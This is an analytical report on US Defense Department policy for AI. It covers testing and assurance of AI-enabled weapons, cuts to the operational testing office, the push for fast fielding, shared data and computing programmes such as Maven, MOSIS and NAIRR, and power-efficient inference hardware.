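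The Air Force had little experience of testing AI in major purchases, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023). The study committee interviewed the service's testing leaders and reported that, except possibly in classified programmes, the Air Force had not yet bought any modern AI through its standard process for major programmes. Its AI projects were research, demonstrations, prototypes or upgrades to existing systems. The committee found that established testing procedures did not carry over directly to AI, and that the difficulty of testing varied with the type of AI. For instance, a route-planning algorithm is straightforward to prove correct, but a neural network that detects targets has quite different vulnerabilities.

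The National Academies committee said that how much testing is enough depends on the urgency, the risks and the needs of users, who will compare the system with what they had before. This comparison can be more useful than a fixed error rate. A target detector that misses one vehicle in 50 may be worth having if human analysts miss one in 10, provided someone has measured the analysts' performance.

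The Department then began to write AI-specific testing rules. In *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which took effect on 9 December 2024, the Department's operational testing office set out responsibilities and procedures for AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Operational testing takes place under realistic conditions, usually late in development. The Department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers developmental testing, which begins earlier, while engineers are still building the system.

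In the guidebook, officials wrote that traditional comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. Their reasons closely resemble JASON's: unpredictable outputs, sensitivity to small changes in input, opaque models, very large numbers of parameters, and dependence on the training data. They advised programmes to involve testers from the start, write requirements that a practical test can check, and supplement physical tests with formal methods. The Department of Defense left the problems of testing generative AI, such as chatbots, to future editions.

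In *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), staff of the Department's chief AI office and outside researchers proposed a way to organise the evidence. Developers start with the claim that, within its defined scope, the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. They break this into smaller claims, decide what evidence each one needs, and collect it during development. The people responsible must accept the argument before the system counts as assured. After fielding, the developers monitor the system and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes, so the framework deals with retraining directly.

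Kapusta and colleagues gave an example of what separate reviews can miss. Security testers look for familiar software flaws in a robot and find none, and a safety board confirms that its mechanical parts are reliable, but neither checks whether an enemy could feed the robot's sensors a deceptive input that causes a dangerous manoeuvre. A single argument covering the whole system makes such a gap easier to notice. But the framework does not set acceptable levels of performance or risk, or prescribe test methods, and Kapusta and colleagues acknowledged that programmes need more detail before they can apply it.

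Good guidance may also fail to reach the people who manage purchases. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, followed a hypothetical AI programme and a hypothetical conventional one through the planning phase of the Department's main process for buying software. They found adequate support for cybersecurity and for building in stages, but weak or missing directions on when to retrain a model and how to deal with declining performance. JASON had told the Department in 2017 that its acquisition process must cope with retraining. Much of the AI-specific advice was in supplementary documents, which left each programme office to interpret it. Experienced offices may fill some of the gaps in the written guidance in practice.

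### The testing office after the 2025 cuts

The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently judges for the Department whether new weapons work. In a memorandum of 27 May 2025, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, the Secretary of Defense cut the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military personnel and ended its contractor support, at least temporarily. The Secretary wrote that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

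The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The testing office's authorised civilian positions fell from 89 in May 2025 to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026. The number of programmes it oversaw fell from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, for several reasons. The remaining staff told GAO they had to cover more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that troops were more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. GAO also found that the changes had streamlined some processes. In June 2026 the testing office was still analysing how many people it needed.

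Oversight is thinnest for programmes on a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reported that only 15 of roughly 110 active middle-tier efforts were on the office's list in February 2026. Some of the office's staff told GAO they feared the military services could use this route to avoid certain tests.

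By August 2026 the office had also removed all its public reports from its website, and two members of Congress had written to the Secretary to object, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). The Project On Government Oversight has put copies of the annual reports and oversight lists online in *POGO Preserves Hidden DOT&E Operational Testing Documents*.

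GAO reviewed weapons in general and did not measure the effect on AI. But losing specialists probably matters more for AI than for most equipment, because testers can't simply follow established procedures and have to judge which unusual conditions to try.

### Faster fielding and the evidence it needs

The main change in testing policy in 2026 came through the Department's AI strategy of 9 January. The Department, which has also called itself the Department of War since 2025, named test and evaluation among the "blockers" to rapid fielding and created a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive requirements not in statute (Department of War, 2026). The board cannot waive tests required by law, but it may be able to waive requirements found only in the Department's own testing manuals.

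In a separate review of testing policy, GAO found that the rules for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely lacked leading practices in product development. GAO reported that the Department agreed to revise its testing policies and, as of March 2026, planned to finish by the end of the year. The Department of War's *Cyber Developmental Test and Evaluation* (2026), a testing manual issued in February, covers cybersecurity and not AI in particular.

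Advocates of speed argue that military AI is a race. In the strategy, the Secretary wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The Department of War wants the latest commercial models in use within 30 days of their public release, and feedback from operators within days. Moving quickly could also be safer, because if new models are more robust than old ones, a long test may keep troops on a worse system. Use in the field can also reveal errors that test planners did not foresee, and JASON warned that operational systems might need to change quickly for that reason.

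Kapusta and colleagues agreed that the Department must field AI faster, but they attributed part of the delay to uncertainty about testing and requirements. They thought clear and consistent requirements would speed up fielding, because developers would know what evidence to produce and would not have to repeat tests for different offices. By this reasoning, removing test requirements could leave developers less certain about what to prove.

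The 30-day target also limits what testers can find out. To show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 in that time, they would need about 1,000 clean trials a day. Software can run that many on a chatbot if it can also mark the answers reliably, but nobody could run that many live trials of an armed vehicle. User feedback will reveal common faults quickly but may take a long time to reveal rare ones, and users may not notice plausible false answers. The Secretary gave no evidence in the strategy that delay is riskier than error.

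The case for speed is strongest for the office systems in RAND's classification, where mistakes often do little harm and someone can correct them, and weakest for weapons, where a rare failure can kill people and an enemy will be trying to cause one. In its strategy, the Department of War nevertheless applied the same expectations of speed to a chatbot service for three million personnel and to AI agents that support battle management, up to and including "kill chain execution".

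## Data, shared computing and chips

JASON found that, increasingly, only large organisations with big labelled data sets and many GPUs could do cutting-edge AI research. In its fourth and fifth recommendations, it asked the Department to help other researchers by providing data from military missions and shared computers for training networks. The sixth recommendation is about running trained networks on small computers inside vehicles or cameras.

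### Why labelled data mattered in 2016

Most deep learning in 2016 depended on examples that people had labelled. JASON thought the lack of large labelled data sets was perhaps the biggest obstacle to using deep learning for a new purpose. A network with millions of weights that learns from only a few hundred pictures can overfit, which means it fits those pictures almost perfectly, including their accidental details, but does badly on new ones. To improve accuracy, developers therefore had to enlarge the network and the data set together. Doubling both quadruples the training time, and developers in 2016 kept their networks small enough to train within two weeks on 8 to 16 GPUs.

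JASON described several ways to train systems with fewer labelled examples. One is to make altered copies of each picture and give them the original's label. Five ways of cropping a picture, two mirrorings, five warps, five exposures and five colour balances give 5 × 2 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,250 versions. These are less useful than 1,250 new photographs, because if the original shows a tank in a desert, all the copies do too.

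Another method uses an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input and so needs no labels. The developer discards the half that rebuilds the picture and trains a small classifier in its place on the available labelled pictures. Transfer learning, which JASON suggested for military images, works because a network's earlier layers detect features common to most images. JASON concluded that such methods could replace labelled data only in special cases.

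### Data that only the Department holds

JASON's main example of a military use was target recognition, which requires many pictures of targets and of things a weapon might mistake for them. JASON did not list the Department's unique data, but officials gave more examples at the December 2018 hearing of the House Armed Services Committee. Lisa Porter mentioned drone video, satellite imagery and signs of attack on computer networks. Dana Deasy, then the Department's chief information officer, described a project to predict when helicopters, planes and ships would need maintenance.

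Companies have their own pictures and maintenance records, but these may be a poor substitute for military data. Porter testified that algorithms trained on images from the internet generally do worse on drone or satellite imagery. For example, people usually photograph a lorry from the side, while a drone may record it from above as a small rectangle.

JASON also wanted the Department to save operational data wherever possible. Researchers can label old recordings years later if the Department keeps them. Operations also produce conditions nobody planned for, and JASON noted that companies had found it very hard to predict all the serious mistakes a system might make.

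### Project Maven and the Joint AI Center

The Department began a large labelling effort soon after JASON's study came out. In April 2017 Robert Work, then Deputy Secretary of Defense, set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video automatically and told its team to organise the labelling of data. Labellers usually draw boxes around the objects in individual frames and name each one. Porter told Congress that preparing training data took an enormous amount of human labour.

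Maven matches JASON's advice about mission data, but there is no evidence that JASON prompted it. Maven's team wanted to give analysts a working tool quickly, while JASON wanted data for research. Deasy said the Department's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center was also applying Maven's tools and lessons to hurricanes and wildfires.

Deasy also promised that the Center would build a "common foundation" of shared data, reusable tools, standards and cloud services. This was close to JASON's fifth recommendation, at least for people inside the Department. Deasy expected data to be the main obstacle, because project teams would have to find the authoritative source, convert different formats and remove duplicates.

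The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data* (2020) found that by March 2020 the Center had taken no steps towards a central repository of data and tools and had no timeline for one. Navy and Marine Corps officials told the auditors that they would benefit from a repository. The Center's officials said that they had lacked the authority to coordinate AI work across the Department until October 2019. They had also spent much of their time hiring, because the first 27 positions went to people on loan for up to six months.

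The DoD Inspector General also found security problems. The four parts of the Department and two contractors it audited did not consistently enforce strong passwords, scan for viruses or monitor their networks for unusual activity. These weaknesses matter for JASON's proposal because a shared collection is a more valuable target than any one project's data. An Army engineer also told the auditors that it was hard to know when public information used to develop AI became Department data that needed protection. Without clear rules, a cautious official may refuse to share anything.

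### What became of the Joint Common Foundation

The Center named its shared platform the Joint Common Foundation. In its March 2022 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, GAO recommended that the Department write a plan for developing the platform and bringing users onto it. GAO also found that the Department's nine AI strategies and plans did not fully describe the resources they required, and that the Department's inventory of AI projects left out classified work.

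The Chief Digital and AI Office replaced the Center in 2022. Officials told GAO that, by January 2023, they had merged the main parts of the Joint Common Foundation into Advana, the Department's data analytics platform, and written a roadmap. In September 2025 the office confirmed that it had stopped supporting the Joint Common Foundation and developed alternatives, which various programmes had adopted. GAO counted the recommendation as implemented, along with five of the other six. The seventh, on who is responsible for what when parts of the Department collaborate on AI, was still open after the Department reorganised the office in August 2025.

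GAO's verdict means that the Department made a plan and replaced the platform. It is weak evidence that researchers, especially those outside the Department, got the data JASON had in mind. An inventory of AI projects also differs from a collection of labelled data, although both can help researchers find out what exists.

In its January 2026 AI strategy, the Department ordered its components to catalogue their data and make it easier for authorised users to obtain. The order addresses the problem Deasy had predicted, but its main purpose is to build and field systems quickly. The Department also buys access to models companies have already trained. This reduces its need for large training platforms but does little for university researchers who want to study how training works.

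### How MOSIS works and what carries over to AI

JASON wanted shared AI resources to be "MOSIS-like". The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute launched MOSIS in 1981 with money from DARPA. Factories make chips on silicon wafers that hold hundreds each. Before MOSIS, a researcher who needed a few experimental chips had to pay tens of thousands of dollars for a whole wafer. MOSIS put designs from many customers on one wafer and charged each customer for the space it used, as Lee explains in *MOSIS 2.0's First Year*. For example, if a wafer costs $50,000 and 50 teams share it equally, each pays $1,000.

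MOSIS also dealt with the factories. Researchers sent it designs in standard formats, at first by email, and received packaged chips. According to MOSIS 2.0's *The Legacy of MOSIS*, the service had 1,706 designs made in the year to June 1985. That year DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) began a joint programme to give university design courses access to chip-making. MOSIS made students' chips for free in spare space on its wafers, according to USC Viterbi's *USC's Free Chips-for-Students Program Marks a Quarter Century* (2005).

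Labelled data suits this model even better than chips do, because many teams can use the same labelled images without adding to the labelling cost, while each chip design needs its own part of a wafer. The Department would also have to pay for checking, updates and security, but it could spread those costs across the teams too.

Shared computing is a harder case. A GPU training one team's network is not available to another, so someone has to decide who goes first. Cloud companies also rent out GPUs by the hour, so researchers don't have to buy a whole cluster the way chip designers once had to buy a whole wafer. A shared platform therefore helps mainly by subsidising computing time, negotiating lower prices and providing expert support.

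Secrecy is the biggest difference between sharing data and sharing wafers. MOSIS customers could share a wafer without seeing each other's designs, but researchers usually need to look at data to work with it. The Department could keep sensitive data on its own computers, let approved researchers send programs to run there, and check the results before releasing them.

MOSIS still operates. Its successor, MOSIS 2.0, belongs to a network of regional chip centres that the Department funds under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, and it shares equipment and expertise as well as wafers. Lee reports that the defence company Northrop Grumman used it to arrange and complete a test at a university laboratory in two weeks, when the legal agreements and preparation would normally have taken months. A shared AI service could spare researchers similar delays if the Department agreed standard terms for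 using its data.

### The National AI Research Resource

The closest match to JASON's shared model is a civilian programme led by NSF, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing, data sets, trained models and support. It began as a pilot in January 2024 and was due to expire two years later, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*. NSF is now making it permanent. By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF's announcement of a centre to run the service. The centre will receive $35 million over five years, according to the San Diego Supercomputer Center (2026), which leads it. NSF has also awarded $24.5 million over five years to a platform that helps researchers find and analyse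 data stored in different places (Bruch, 2026).

Companies supply much of NAIRR's computing. NVIDIA pledged $24 million worth and Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits. Another partner offered a million GPU-hours, enough to run 1,000 GPUs for about six weeks. That is a lot for a university group, but far less than the leading companies use to train their largest models. NAIRR therefore lets more people do AI research, but large organisations keep the advantage that worried JASON.

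The Department has a small part in NAIRR. NSF lists the Department's contribution as expertise in managing and allocating computing time, plus a toolkit for responsible AI, while DARPA provides open-source tools. Neither contribution includes mission data or GPU time. Other agencies supply data on subjects such as farming and health, and one part of NAIRR, run by the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Energy, is exploring secure ways to work with non-public data. The Department of Defense could adapt that approach for its sensitive but unclassified data.

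### What pretrained models changed

JASON's chapter on deep learning contained an early sign that labels might become less important. It explained that developers could train a network on language by showing it a sentence one word at a time and having it predict the next word. The next word is already in the text, so nobody has to label anything. Developers later used this method on vast amounts of text, and the resulting models can do many tasks from a written instruction. An office that wanted to sort maintenance reports by type of fault might have needed thousands of labelled examples in 2016, but may now need none for a first attempt.

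In 2018, when members of Congress asked about a race with China for data, Porter replied that the answer "can't just be about labelling data" and that DARPA was looking for algorithms that needed less labelled data.

Pretrained models help less when the Department's data is unlike any public data. A model trained on the internet has learned from millions of photographs but probably very few military sonar recordings. Porter's warning about drone imagery supports this, but it predates today's general-purpose models and is a poor guide to the size of the gap in 2026. The Department uses frontier models adapted for the military, which may mean that the public versions do not meet all its needs, though some of that adaptation may concern permitted uses and security instead of accuracy.

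Whatever data a model learned from, testers still need labels to evaluate it, because they can't count errors without knowing the right answers. A test set can be far smaller than a training set, but it has to include rare and difficult conditions, and experts may have to label it. Data that the Department has never published is especially useful for testing, because a commercial model can't have been trained on it.

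Pretraining has therefore weakened the case for labelling everything, particularly text. Much of the remaining labelling is now done for evaluation and fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, specialised data set). Pretraining has also strengthened JASON's case for saving operational data, since developers can now train models on unlabelled recordings.

### Why training and inference need different chips

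JASON estimated that training a network took between 10¹⁸ and 10²¹ operations. A single 2016 GPU, running about 10¹³ operations a second, would need between a day and three years. Training also required storing every layer's output for a whole batch of examples, for later use in back-propagation. These outputs took up between 4 and 400 gigabytes. Most developers stored each number in 32 bits, because training changes the weights by tiny amounts that a less precise format might round away.

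Inference is much simpler than training. The computer can discard each layer's output once it has calculated the next layer. It also doesn't send errors backwards, so it does about a third of the work per image. Eight bits per number are usually accurate enough. But inference may have to run on a drone with a small battery and a radio link that an enemy can jam, while training can take place in a data centre.

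The size of the network matters on a drone because reading its weights from memory uses power. Suppose a network has 60 million weights, about as many as AlexNet, and the drone analyses 30 images a second. At 32 bits each, the weights take up 240 megabytes (MB). JASON put the energy needed to read 32 bits from a separate memory chip at 640 trillionths of a joule, compared with 5 trillionths for memory on the processor itself. If the processor reads every weight from the separate chip once per image, it uses 60,000,000 × 640 × 10⁻¹² ≈ 0.04 joules per image, or about 1.2 watts.

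| Version of the network | Memory | Power to read the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 60 million weights, 32 bits each | 240 MB | about 1.2 watts |
| 60 million weights, 8 bits each | 60 MB | about 0.3 watts |
| 6 million weights, 8 bits each, stored on the processor | 6 MB | less than 0.001 watts |

The figures in the last row apply only if developers can remove 90% of the weights, and they exclude the space needed to record which ones remain. A drone's motors use far more than 1.2 watts, but the power needed to run the network rises with its size. With six billion weights, which is small for a language model in 2026, the first version would need 24 gigabytes and about 115 watts.

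### Smaller networks and special chips

Developers can save memory by designing a compact network from the start. SqueezeNet matched AlexNet's accuracy with a fiftieth of the weights, and after compression it took up 0.47 MB, compared with AlexNet's 240 MB. Developers can also remove connections from a trained network, which makes it sparse. JASON reported that fully connected layers, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before, typically kept their accuracy with only 10% of their weights. Convolutional layers needed about 30%. For drone video, developers can save more by using a simple network to pick out the parts of a picture that may contain something interesting and ignore the sky and empty ground.

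Sparse networks also need less calculation. If 10% of the weights remain and 30% of the inputs to a layer are not zero, only 3% of the original multiplications are needed. GPUs are poor at exploiting this because they work best when applying the same operation to long, regular blocks of numbers. An accelerator can be designed to skip the zeros. One research design, the Efficient Inference Engine, did this and kept its compressed weights on the chip.

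A specialized chip is not always more efficient than a GPU. DianNao, an early accelerator from Chinese and French researchers, could do about a trillion operations per joule, ignoring memory. Because it fetched all its data from separate memory chips, the real figure was 42 billion, which JASON judged substantially worse than a GPU. JASON expected improved GPUs to nearly match accelerators in training and to close much of the gap in inference. This helps explain why it recommended GPU platforms for researchers but only a survey of possible uses for accelerators.

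Companies have since brought many inference chips to market, and NAIRR offers some researchers time on chips made by Groq. The Department would now have to show that a commercial chip can't do the job before paying for its own. It might be able to show this for equipment that has to survive radiation or run on very little power. Making a custom chip has also become somewhat easier. MOSIS 2.0 signed an agreement in 2026 that gives its customers a direct route from shared prototypes to production in the United States, as James reported in *MOSIS Partners With GlobalFoundries, Extending 40-Year Prototyping Legacy* (2026).

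The larger risk is that changes in network design will make a chip obsolete. The accelerators JASON described suited the image networks of 2016, and most leading language models now use a different design, the transformer. Both kinds of network rely heavily on matrix multiplication, so a flexible accelerator could run either, but a chip designed specifically for one kind could be out of date before the vehicle carrying it enters service.
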